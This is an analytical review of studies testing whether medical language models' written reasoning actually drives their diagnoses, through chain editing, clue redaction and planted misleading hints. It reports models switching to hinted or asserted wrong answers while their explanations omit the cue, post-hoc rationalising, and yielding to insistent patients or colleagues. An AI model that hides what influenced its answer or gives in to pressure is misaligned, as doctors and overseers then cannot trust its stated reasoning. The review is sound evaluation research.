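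One patient had pain in the upper right abdomen soon after surgery to remove the gallbladder. From the history alone, Decision2Care gave gallbladder inflammation a probability of 0.89, although the organ was gone, and pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs) a probability of 0.05. The probability of embolism rose to 0.45 after an abdominal CT scan and to 0.96 after a chest CT, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 29 for the chest scan. In a patient with meningitis, the probability of that disease fell from 0.43 to 0.12 after a clear MRI scan, then rose to 0.76 after a spinal fluid test.

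In 10 of the 12 diseases, the largest average rise in the probability of the true disease followed a test that medical guidelines use to diagnose it. Bao and colleagues also removed results and repeated the diagnosis. Removing the two pancreatic enzymes lowered accuracy by 54 points on the 37 pancreatitis cases that had them, while removing any other source of information made no difference. This showed that the answer depended on the enzymes, which a written chain of thought alone could not have established.

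Jev still doesn't do a Bayesian calculation. At each step it rereads the whole record and produces new probabilities, rather than multiplying the old odds by a likelihood ratio. The system also requests the list of probable diseases separately from the final diagnosis. The true disease was at the top of the list in 93.3% of runs, but the final diagnosis was correct in only 86.5%, so the top disease and the final diagnosis must have differed in at least 6.8% of runs. Many of these runs probably involve gallbladder inflammation, which the system often recorded as gallstones without inflammation.

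*Beyond Calibration* (2026) tests whether Jev's probabilities are coherent. The probabilities of a statement and its opposite should add up to 1, and Jev's total was off by 0.064. The total for the language model Qwen3.8-27B was off by 0.122 when it stated its probabilities in words and by 0.293 when the researchers took them from the first token of its answer. But when Jev judged three mutually exclusive options one at a time, their probabilities added up to 0.14 too much.

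Coherent probabilities can also be wrong about patients. Bao and colleagues did not test whether diseases given a probability of 0.9 are present nine times out of ten. When the system's confidence in its diagnosis was at least 0.70, it was right in 265 of 269 cases. In each of the four errors, a single imaging report had pushed the confidence above 0.70. One report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis", an inflamed gallbladder, and the system diagnosed cholecystitis, although the hospital had recorded pancreatitis.

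### What the arithmetic can establish

Few studies have tested Bayesian prompts directly. Savage and colleagues graded the diagnoses that models gave under a Bayesian prompt, but not the probabilities. On GPT-4, that prompt had the lowest accuracy of the five they tested. Yamin and colleagues wrote a prompt that tells the model to start from a prior and update it, but their comparison of prompts covers a different one. Their Bayesian prompt also limits the reply to two numbers, so there would be no written calculation to check.

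Someone could start with the responses that Savage and colleagues published, work out the likelihood ratio implied by each step in GPT-4's Bayesian chains, and then see whether the same finding gets a similar ratio in similar patients.

If the numbers in a chain break the rules of probability, the model did not reach its answer by correctly applying Bayes' theorem to them. The diagnosis may still be right, and the numbers may still have influenced it, since a model could make a mistake in the second step and then choose the disease with the highest resulting probability.

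Numbers that satisfy Bayes' theorem don't show that the model used them to reach its diagnosis. The fat embolism exemplar needs likelihood ratios that multiply to about 3,000 to raise the probability from 0.05% to 60%. A model that had already chosen fat embolism could write 100, 5 and 6, or 50, 10 and 6, and the arithmetic would be correct either way. Yamin and colleagues prove a similar limit for their own tests. A model that passes is indistinguishable from a rational decision-maker who holds the stated belief, but they call this "closer to failing to falsify the belief report" than to proving it.

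A correct diagnosis doesn't show that the model used the calculation in its chain. *Counting Clues* (2025) finds that a simple program that ranks diagnoses by how often they occur with the clues can match a language model on diagnosis questions, so very different procedures can be equally accurate. A more direct test would be to change a number in the chain, such as cutting the ratio for petechiae from 105 to 2, and see whether the model still answers fat embolism.

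## Tests that edit the case or the written reasoning

Comparing prompts can show that an instruction changes the diagnosis, but not that the diagnosis depends on the chain. To test that, researchers have to step in between the question and the answer. They let the model write its reasoning, delete or alter part of it, and have the model continue from the altered text. The case stays the same, so the test compares

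P(answer | case, chain) with P(answer | case, edited chain).

If the edit itself changes the answer, the model causally used that part of the chain.

Other researchers edit the case, for example by deleting the scratching sound from the chest-pain vignette, and ask the question again from the start. This compares

P(answer | case) with P(answer | edited case).

Editing the case can show which findings the diagnosis depends on, and researchers can check whether the chain cites those findings. It can't show whether the model used its chain, because the model writes a new chain for the edited case, and the missing sound could affect the diagnosis through that chain or without it.

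### The origin of chain editing

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the main ways of editing a chain of thought. They tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly outside medicine, and collected 100 chains for each question. In one test, they cut the chain short and asked for the answer immediately. In another, a second model put a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued from there.

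In one of their word problems, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those people own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. The inserted sentence gave the second figure as 20%. Although the question still contained the correct figure, the model calculated 6% and chose the nearest option below it, 4.67%.

The chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Much of the reasoning about school science seems to have been what Lanham and colleagues call "post-hoc", meaning that the model produced it after the answer was already settled.

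How much the model relied on its chain had little to do with how much the chain improved its score. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, chains raised accuracy by only 1 point, yet the model relied on them more there than on any other set except the algebra one. A chain can apparently change many answers with little gain in accuracy.

Smaller models also relied more on their chains. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model, probably because the larger model could answer many of the questions without reasoning. If the same is true in medicine, today's best models should rely less on their chains for exam questions, which they nearly always get right, than for difficult cases.

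Some evidence from outside medicine supports this. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) had models answer questions after reading part of a chain written by a different model. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, reading the end of the chain raised accuracy by 10.9 points over reading the question alone. Because the models that improved had not written the chains, this shows that the chains contained useful information, but not that the models that wrote them relied on it.

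### Fourteen models and thirty kinds of edit

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) applied both designs to medicine. They tested nine ordinary open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, two small reasoning models, and three commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5). They took 200 questions each from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the medical part of MMLU, a general exam set. The study used 17 kinds of edit to the chain and 13 to the question, and produced about 364,000 answers in all.

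Their main measure, the chain-decoupling rate, is the share of edits to the question after which the chain doesn't reflect the edit and the answer stays the same. The edits changed the patient's age or sex, negated a finding ("reports fever" became "does not report fever") or reversed a word for severity.

Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose acetazolamide when asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. Xu and colleagues then changed "acute" to "chronic" in the question. In its new chain of thought, the model described mountain sickness as "also known as acute mountain sickness", reasoned about the acute illness and chose acetazolamide again.

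For the eleven open models, including the two reasoning models, the results were:

| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain mentions the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Chain doesn't mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The chain-decoupling rate was therefore 72.9%. It ranged from 25.6% for Meditron-7B, a medical model that often changed its answer for no visible reason, to 95.9% for BioMistral-7B, whose chains were only about 20 words long. Excluding the two models with such short chains, the overall rate was 68.5%.

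The program that produced these figures searched each chain for the new word, so it could miss a chain that expressed the change differently. Xu and colleagues checked this by having another language model judge the chains by meaning. The rate was 74.3%, so poor word matching doesn't explain the result.

However, the 72.9% comes only from small models, the largest of which has 14 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues could not calculate the rate for the commercial models because they had not saved the chains those models wrote after the edits.

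### What an unchanged chain can show

In this test, keeping the original answer after an edit is usually not a mistake. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions, and for 98.5% of them, neither thought the edit had clearly made the original answer wrong. The criticism of the models is therefore based on what their chains of thought omit.

Some of those omissions are reasonable, because a good chain can often leave out the patient's age or sex. Each open model received 965 of these edits, and about 60% of them changed age or sex, judging by the rates at which Xu and colleagues could apply each kind of edit. The chain for the woman who had hiked in Mississippi, for example, could rely on the fungus in her lung fluid whether she was 40 or 75.

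Other edits may have made the case hard to believe. The age edits changed the ages of patients between 18 and 60 to 5, 12, 75 or 85, so the man with the stent and the recent heart attack could have become a 12-year-old. One clinician judged 27% of the edited questions invalid, and the other 6%.

A deeper problem is that the chain-decoupling rate doesn't measure whether the answer differs from what the chain supports. Suppose a model always takes its answer from its chain but overlooks the word "chronic" when writing the chain. Both the chain and the answer will then be about acute mountain sickness. Xu and colleagues would count this as decoupling, although the answer depended entirely on the chain. The chain might even be faithful, because it accurately shows that the model answered the original question. The 72.9% rate does show that these models often overlook changes to the case, which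 is a separate worry.

The 16.6% of edits that changed the answer but not the relevant part of the chain look like better evidence of decoupling. Even this evidence is uncertain, because the chain could have changed in some other way that the test didn't measure.

### Mild edits to the chain

Editing the chain tests its influence more directly. In 12 of the 14 models, the edits changed accuracy by less than 2 points on average, and the median change was about zero. Xu and colleagues conclude that the chain does not determine the answer.

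Many answers still changed, even though accuracy was equal. The table shows the share of answers that changed in the seven open models for which Xu and colleagues report truncation results. The first two columns of figures are for edits to the chain of thought, and the last two are for edits to the question.

| Model | Chain cut short | Irrelevant note in chain | Severity reversed | Irrelevant sentence in question |
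|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 15% | 10% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 3% | 4% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 16% | 13% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11% | 3% | 11% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17% | 1% | 11% | 19% |
| Meditron-7B | 53% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| Med42-8B | 23% | 5% | 12% | 26% |

Cutting the chain short changed between 11% and 53% of answers. The models ran without random sampling, so the edits caused these changes. Some might reflect a general sensitivity to any edit, but the irrelevant note is a rough control for that. In every model, cutting the chain changed more answers than adding the note did, by 8 to 18 percentage points. The content of the chain therefore probably mattered in a minority of cases, even in these models.

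Adding a sentence such as "The patient drinks three cups of coffee daily" to the question changed more answers than reversing the severity of the illness did, in all seven models. The comparison is rough because the two edits applied to different sets of questions, with only about 14% containing a word for severity. It still suggests that many of the changed answers had little to do with medicine. The two clinicians reviewed 75 changed answers from the edited questions and agreed that 10 were harmful.

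The chain edits were also too mild to test whether the answer depended on the chain. None replaced the diagnosis with a different one. One kind shifted a number by up to 7, and another inserted a general remark such as "Observe that the question uses standard notation." When an edit removed a step, the model could write it again, because it still had the whole question and continued reasoning from the cut. An answer that stayed the same after these edits might still depend heavily on the chain.

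### Decorative and misleading chains

Xu and colleagues also compared CoT prompts with direct ones on the nine ordinary open models. The median change with CoT was a loss of 0.4 points, which they take as a third sign that the chain doesn't affect the answer. But Qwen2.5-7B lost 10.7 points, Llama-3.1-8B lost 12.1 and Meditron-7B lost 15.4. For Llama's score to fall by 12 points, the CoT prompt must have turned at least 12% of its answers from right to wrong. The most likely reason is that the model followed a bad chain, which would mean the chain did affect the answer.

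Telling a model to rely on its chain of thought made little difference. Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini that its answer must follow from its written steps. Edits that altered the medical evidence or the reasoning then changed 4.4% of its answers, up from 3.2%, but harmless edits also changed slightly more answers than before.

Xu and colleagues call a chain "decorative" if it does not causally drive the choice of answer. An unfaithful chain must also misdescribe what did drive the choice. For example, a model might recognise fat embolism at once and then correctly list the surgery and the petechiae as its reasons. The distinction is sensible, and summaries of the work should keep it. A decorative chain could still help a doctor check the answer, and Xu and colleagues say that their tests do not establish that the chains mislead anyone.

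### Edits that point to another answer

A stronger test alters the chain so that it supports a different answer. *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) did this with two small medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma-4B, which answer questions about X-rays and other scans. A separate language model changed one clinical detail in each chain, such as whether a finding was present, and recorded the answer that the new text implied. The medical model then answered directly after the edited chain, as if it had written the chain itself.

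LLaVA-Med gave the answer implied by the edited reasoning in 73.5% of cases, and MedGemma did so in 61.6%. Rewording the reasoning without changing any medical facts altered only 3.3% and 0.5% of their answers, so the models were responding to the content of the reasoning rather than its wording.

This is the best evidence that medical models' chains can causally affect their answers, but the task made such an effect easy to produce. The chains averaged 11 words for LLaVA-Med and 30 for MedGemma, and many of the questions had yes-or-no answers. One LLaVA-Med chain reads "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image". If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, changing that sentence practically determines the answer. Diagnosing from a long vignette takes more inference, and the vignette contains more evidence against a false step.

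LLaVA-Med and MedGemma usually changed their answers when an edit to the chain changed whether a finding was present (86.0% and 74.3% of cases), but did so much less often when the edit swapped left and right (17.2% and 47.4%). A doctor who read "left" in the chain could not assume that the answer depended on it.

The results also depended on how the researchers supplied the edited chain. When they put the same text into the prompt under the label "Evidence", LLaVA-Med followed it only 33.3% of the time, and MedGemma 55.9%. Researchers using only this method would have concluded that LLaVA-Med's answers mostly don't follow its reasoning.

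Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, give another reason why edits can seem to have no effect. In their experiments on reasoning models making decisions in invented scenarios, sentences that the researchers wrote had small and unstable effects, and the models often ignored or soon overrode them. Replacement sentences drawn from the model's own possible continuations had larger effects. Xu and colleagues' remarks about standard notation are an extreme case, because a model would never have written them in a medical chain.

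Macar and colleagues also found that an idea often returns later in the chain after researchers remove it. To address this, they generate many continuations from the same point and compare how often each answer occurs. They repeat the removal until the idea no longer returns, and only then measure its effect.

Models may also differ too much for one figure to describe them all. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) tests how models handle unreliable documents. Inserting a mistake into the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered its accuracy from 78.1% to 28.0%. The same test hardly affected three Claude models. According to the paper, the effect on Gemini is an upper limit, because the inserted text may have acted partly as an instruction. Nobody has run a comparable test on the best current models with diagnostic cases.

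### Removing the clues that a model cites

The commercial models that most people use don't generally let researchers edit the chain and continue from it. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) edited the case instead. They gave 100 MedQA questions to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to give its answer and up to five reasoning steps, and each step had to quote the words in the question that it relied on. They then replaced the quoted words in the question with "REDACTED", one quotation at a time, and asked the question again. The study also tested planted hints, the position of the answer options, and how physicians and laypeople rate the responses.

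About 10% of these removals changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues removed words from the question, and the model then reasoned afresh, so the experiment measured how many of the cited clues were individually necessary. It did not test whether the model used its written reasoning. Afolabi and colleagues nevertheless infer that only 10% of the reasoning steps were causal and that many of the explanations were probably rationalisations. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, repeats this inference and incorrectly describes the experiment as removing steps from the reasoning.

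A model can use a clue even if removing that clue wouldn't change its answer. One of the questions describes a baby boy with repeated bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. The answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disease. Suppose a model names it whenever at least two of these four clues are present, and only then. Removing any one clue leaves three, so the answer stays the same and none of the four counts as causal. Yet the model used all of them, and removing three would change its answer.

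This case is overdetermined, as many exam questions are, because their writers want one answer to be clearly best. The multiple-choice options add to the problem. None of the other four diseases listed would explain silver hair or light skin, so either clue rules them out. A doctor would presumably give the same diagnosis without one of the clues, and nobody would call the doctor's explanation a rationalisation for that reason.

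Like a vignette, a chain of thought can contain more support for an answer than the model needs. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single step almost never had a meaningful effect, because the model could recover the answer from the other steps. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) addresses this by testing each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in them altered. A step that makes no difference in the first test may matter in the second. A similar test for a vignette would remove clues in groups, or start with almost none and add them back.

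### Correcting errors by chance

Afolabi and colleagues' second argument is that removing clues seemed to help. They compare the "damage rate", the share of removals that spoil an answer the model originally got right, with the "rescue rate", the share that correct an answer it originally got wrong. The rescue rate was higher for all three models, by 28 percentage points for GPT-5, 16 for Gemini and 4 for Claude. They conclude that removing reasoning steps improved predictions more often than it harmed them.

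That doesn't follow, because the two rates have very different denominators. GPT-5 got 92 questions right and 8 wrong, Gemini 89 and 11, and Claude 86 and 14. The rescue rates therefore rest on 8 to 14 questions per model, and only GPT-5's difference was statistically significant (interval 2 to 54 points). Overall, the removals lowered average accuracy by 2 points for GPT-5, 5 for Gemini and 1 for Claude. Together with the reported rates, these drops imply that a typical removal made about 5 of GPT-5's correct answers wrong and corrected about 3 of its wrong ones. The figures are roughly 8 and 3 for Gemini, and 2 and 1 for Claude.

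Chance alone would also make the rescue rate higher than the damage rate. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p each time, then across two runs it is as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, with probability p(1 − p) in each case. Rerunning many questions without any edit should therefore spoil as many answers as it corrects. But the damage rate is the number spoiled divided by the number the model first got right, while the rescue rate is the number corrected divided by the number it first got wrong. With 92 right and 8 wrong, the expected rescue rate is 92/8 = 11.5 times the damage rate.

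This matters because Afolabi and colleagues used the models' default settings, which normally include some randomness, and report no unedited rerun for comparison. Some of the 10% of changes could be due to chance. As in the comparisons of prompts, a test that compares one answer before an edit with one after it counts every chance disagreement as an effect of the edit.

The redaction itself could also have had an effect, because it signals that something is missing, and the model might infer what it was from the surrounding sentence. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest repeating the test with a more neutral replacement.

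### Are wrong answers better explained?

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six models with 150 MedQA questions. Each model answered and named the key clinical concepts behind its choice. The researchers removed each concept from the question in turn and asked again. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer, which they take as the share of cited concepts that were causally necessary.

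Bolla and colleagues also collected the data needed to judge how much of this was chance. They asked every unedited question ten times and recorded how consistent the answers were, and they had GPT-4o-mini reword each question in three ways meant to keep the medical content the same.

If a model gives its most common answer in a fraction m of runs, the probability that two runs disagree is between 1 − m and 2(1 − m), however the remaining answers are spread. The last column of the table applies these bounds to the published consistency figures, on the assumption that the removal test used the same amount of randomness as the repeated runs.

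| Model | Changed after removing a concept | Changed after rewording | Expected between two unedited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% | 8–16% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 30% | 17–34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 14% | 8–16% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% | 9–18% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 10% | 4–8% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 51% | 27–54% |

On average, harmless rewording changed about 22.5% of answers, nearly as many as removing a cited concept did. For GLM, MiniMax and OpenBioLLM, removal changed no more answers than chance or rewording might have. For the other three models, it changed clearly more, so some of the concepts they cited affected their answers.

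One of the worked examples shows how a random change of answer could be counted as a causal effect. In a case about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, GPT-4o-mini cites five concepts, including "DiGeorge Syndrome" and "Hypoparathyroidism". Bolla and colleagues count these two as causal because removing them changed the answer, but neither term appears in the case as they quote it. Removing them would either leave the question unchanged, in which case the answer changed by chance, or alter an answer option, which is a different test.

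The share of concepts that were individually necessary is probably below 23.3%, because some of the flips would have happened anyway by chance. But the models could have used far more than 23.3% of the concepts, because a model can use a clue that it could do without (overdetermination).

In the study's best-known result, which Bolla and colleagues call the "correctness paradox", removing a cited concept changed 21.2% of answers that were originally correct but 39.8% of those that were wrong. They suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then rationalise them, which would make the explanations for wrong answers more faithful.

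A model that is merely unsure of some questions would produce the same pattern. If a model always gets 70 of 100 questions right and gets each of the other 30 right half the time, its first run will have about 85 right answers and 15 wrong ones. Even if removing a concept has no effect, about 7.5 of the 85 right answers (9%) and 7.5 of the 15 wrong ones (50%) will change on the second run. The wrong answers appear much more sensitive to the edit because they all come from questions on which the model is unsure.

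Overdetermination, where many clues point to the same answer, would add to the gap. Models tend to get such questions right, and removing one clue matters least on them. Bolla and colleagues found that removals mattered less on easier questions and on questions that a model answered more consistently. Both accounts of the gap predict this, and neither requires a model's explanations to be less faithful when its answer is correct.

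The paradox might still be partly real. The ten unedited runs could settle this if someone subtracted each question's rate of disagreement in those runs before comparing right answers with wrong ones. Until then, the paradox isn't good evidence about faithfulness.

Bolla and colleagues also report that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. The low overlap probably reflects differences in wording as much as differences in reasoning, since even the concepts cited by the same model overlapped by only 3% to 13% from one run to the next.

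### Measuring effects over many runs

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, handle random variation much better. They took 30 MedQA questions about patients and had GPT-4o remove one concept at a time, such as the vital signs or the patient's age. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered each version 50 times. For each concept C, the researchers compared the two sets of answers with

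effect(C) = D_KL( P(answer | case without C) ‖ P(answer | case) ).

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. A statistical model pooled the results from similar concepts to make the estimates less noisy.

They also measured how often the model's explanations implied that each concept had influenced the answer. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between this frequency and the concepts' measured effects. It is 1 if the explanations cite concepts in exact proportion to their effects, and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

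GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 (90% interval 0.18 to 0.77), GPT-4o 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) and Claude 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59). All three scores are positive, so the explanations probably contain some information about what influenced the answers. But the intervals range from almost no relationship to a strong one, and they overlap too much to rank the models.

Matton and colleagues' measure also treats some omissions differently from Xu and colleagues' chain-decoupling rate. Removing demographic details such as age and sex had little effect on the two GPT models' answers, and the explanations seldom cited those details. Matton and colleagues count such omissions as faithful, but under the chain-decoupling rate, a chain fails if it doesn't mention a changed age and keeps the same answer. Matton and colleagues' reading is more convincing, because an explanation should leave out details that didn't affect the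 answer.

They also found a clear failure, in which none of Claude's explanations mentioned the concept that most affected its answer. The question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice. She has low blood pressure and a slow pulse, insists that she is fat, and refuses fluids and food. The question asks for the best long-term treatment. The concept left out was her mental state on arrival, which had an effect of 0.32. Nearly all of the explanations mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, and her refusal of treatment, at 0.10.

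With 50 runs of each version, chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large. The edit is a more likely source of error. The sentence that describes her as alert and oriented also describes her as anorexic, and if GPT-4o removed both descriptions, the effect may have come from losing the word "anorexic". Matton and colleagues report that GPT-4o's edits were generally good but sometimes contained mistakes.

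Repeated runs don't help when two findings point to the same disease. Removing either one may have no effect on the answer, and an explanation that accurately cites both will then lower the score. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, and they suggest removing several at once. With five clues, that means up to 31 edited versions of each case instead of 5, or 1,550 answers per model at 50 runs each.

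## Tests that plant a misleading cue

In some tests, researchers add a cue to the case that shouldn't decide the diagnosis, such as a sentence naming a wrong option as the correct one. If the model's answer changes to that option, they know the cue influenced it and can check whether the chain of thought mentions the cue. When researchers instead remove a finding and the answer stays the same, the result is hard to interpret, because a good model may not have needed that finding.

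Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). This and similar cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36% on 13 general reasoning tasks. The cue hardly ever appeared in the chains of thought, which contained other reasons for the wrong answer.

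Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) extended the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, it was mentioned in the chain of thought an average of 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

### Cue-following and acknowledgement

These tests produce two numbers. Cue-following is the share of cases in which the model picks the cued option with the cue but not without it. Acknowledgement is the share of chains that mention the cue, and it should be calculated only from cases in which the cue changed the answer. For example, if a model answers 100 questions with a wrong hint and switches to the hinted option on 20 of them, its cue-following rate is 20%, and acknowledgement should be calculated from those 20 chains.

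| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chains that mention the hint, of 20 switched answers | 16 | 2 |
| Chains that mention the hint, of 80 other answers | 0 | 48 |
| Acknowledgement over all answers | 16% | 50% |
| Acknowledgement over switched answers | 80% | 10% |

When the hint changed model B's answer, the chain of thought left the hint out 18 times out of 20. Model B looks more open over all 100 answers because nearly all of its mentions of the hint come from cases where the hint didn't change the answer, for example because the model considered and rejected it.

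Even when a test counts only switched answers, some of the switches are due to chance. Those answers would have moved to the hinted option on a second run without any hint, so the hint had no influence for the chain of thought to mention. If 4% of answers move to the hinted option with a weak hint and 3% do on a plain rerun, about three quarters of the switches are due to chance. A model that mentioned the hint exactly when it used it would then mention it in only about 25% of the switched answers.

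### A bare hint on examination questions

Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to the 100 MedQA questions from their redaction test. Each model wrote two to four sentences of reasoning and then chose an answer letter. A program searched the reasoning for mentions of the hint.

| Model | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Mentioned the wrong hint |
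|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Claude mentioned the hint in 51% of all 100 runs, including those in which it rejected the hint. The published breakdown implies that it also mentioned the hint in 41 of the 80 runs in which it followed it, or about 51%.

Hints that named the right option changed 9 to 14 answers per model, but none of the explanations, including Claude's, mentioned them. Claude apparently mentioned a hint only when it conflicted with the case. A reader who relied on Claude's mentions would learn of misleading hints half of the time and never learn of correct ones.

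It is less clear that Claude is more open than the other two, because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reason privately before they write, and the program read only the short explanation that followed. Claude's 300-token limit left little room for hidden reasoning, so its explanation was probably all of its reasoning. GPT-5 may have discussed the hint at length in its private reasoning.

Afolabi and colleagues also tested a cue much like Turpin and colleagues' reordered options. They gave the models three worked examples whose correct answers were all B, then a question with a different correct answer. The models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time, so the pattern didn't make them favour B.

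Three Bs in a row may have pushed Gemini away from answering B again, perhaps by making a fourth seem unlikely. Gemini scored 80% when the correct answer to the final question was B and 97% when it wasn't, a gap too large to be chance on 100 questions. No model's explanation mentioned the position of the answers.

### Seven kinds of hint

In *MedOmni-45°*, Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 1,804 medical questions with seven kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion, a supposed clinical guideline, a highlighted option and a reminder of the model's own earlier answer. For each question, they wrote two versions of each kind of hint, pointing to different options. Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

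GPT-4o and o4-mini-high scored about 10 percentage points higher than the open models at resisting the hints. But GPT-4o scored only 20% to 30% at acknowledging them, while QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, scored up to 84%. The researchers left o4-mini-high out of that comparison because it often gave no reasoning.

The published formula for acknowledgement divides by all hinted runs, including those in which the answer didn't switch. Under that formula, QwQ-32B could get its reported 84% only by switching at least 84% of its answers, yet it resisted hints better than average. The reported scores are therefore presumably the share of switched answers in which the model acknowledged the hint.

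Chance may explain one of the worst results. The reminder of an earlier answer rarely changed the models' answers, and on average they acknowledged it less than 10% of the time. Ji and colleagues see this as a serious loss of transparency. But they ran the models with some randomness, so many of the few changes might have happened without the reminder.

### Assertions and false evidence

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, compared two kinds of cue on 8,627 questions. One was a false clinical claim that supported a wrong option, such as an incorrect statement about which bile duct drains part of the liver. The other was a bare assertion, such as "The correct answer is D." The table shows how often each model chose the wrong option the cue supported.

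| Model | No cue | False evidence | Bare assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B (a small version of DeepSeek-R1) | 12% | 63% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8% | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5% | 21% | 49% |

The bare assertion changed more answers than the false evidence did in all three models. Chance explains few of these changes. When R1-14B answered questions again without a cue, about 5% of its correct answers moved to the target option, compared with 69% with false evidence and 86% with an assertion.

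GPT-4.1 then judged, for 1,153 of the questions, whether the cue appeared in the chain and in the visible response. The published rates cover all answers, but readers can use the counts in the appendix to estimate the rates for answers that followed the cue.

| Visible responses that mention the cue | False evidence: all answers | False evidence: when followed | Assertion: all answers | Assertion: when followed |
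|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 90% | about 99% | 27% | about 23% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 46% | about 83% | 7% | about 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | about 95% | 13% | about 16% |

GPT-5.4 left the false evidence out of about half of its responses, but nearly all of those responses had ignored the claim. When the model followed the claim, it almost always mentioned it. With the bare assertion, the model failed by either measure.

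When the prompt included false evidence, the judge counted a response as mentioning that evidence even if the model presented it as its own knowledge. A doctor reading such a response could check the claim but would not know that it came from the prompt.

When an answer followed either cue, the chain mentioned that cue much more often than the visible response did: 88% versus 58% of the time for R1-14B, and 98% versus 38% for gpt-oss-120b. GPT-5.4's chain isn't available. These rates are far higher than Chen and colleagues', but the models, the cues and the definition of a mention all differ.

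### Colleagues, patients and earlier cases

A line that announces the correct answer is unlike most of what a model would read in a hospital. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, used a colleague's opinion instead. They gave GPT-4o, Qwen3.7-plus and Claude Sonnet 5 308 examination-style cases and added a sentence stating a clinician's rank and chosen option. When the models would otherwise have disagreed with the clinician, they adopted a medical student's answer 2% to 4% of the time and a specialist's 6% to 14% of the time.

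Those rates are far below the 74% to 85% that Afolabi and colleagues found. The models differ, but the wording of the cue probably matters more, because "the correct answer is B" reads like an answer key, while a colleague's choice is only an opinion.

Arguments swayed the model more than a physician's rank did. When a physician told the model that it was wrong and gave a plausible but invented argument for another option, the model abandoned about 30% of its correct answers. The physician's country also had a small effect. GPT-4o adopted a physician's answer in 6.4% of cases when the physician was from the United States and in 4.3% when the physician was from Cameroon.

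Correct advice changed answers more often than wrong advice did. When Zhu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 that a physician had been right in all nine previous cases, it changed 11% of its correct answers to wrong ones and corrected 70% of its wrong answers. It may have distinguished good advice from bad, or it may only have been less confident in the answers it had got wrong. The researchers didn't ask for written reasoning, so the study can't measure how often the model would have acknowledged the advice in its reasoning.

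In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) had a simulated patient insist on a diagnosis over three turns without adding any symptoms. Across nine models and 1,391 cases, when the patient's diagnosis was wrong but close to the right one, the models adopted it 32% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 11% of these conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 16%. When the patient insisted on an invented disease, Gemma-3-27B accepted it half the time.

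Not all of these changes favoured the patient's belief. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 42% of the conversations about a close alternative, mostly to something the patient hadn't suggested. A control patient who expressed doubt without naming a disease also prompted many changes, more than most patients who named one. A test that counted every change as cue-following would not distinguish agreement with the patient from a general tendency to back down.

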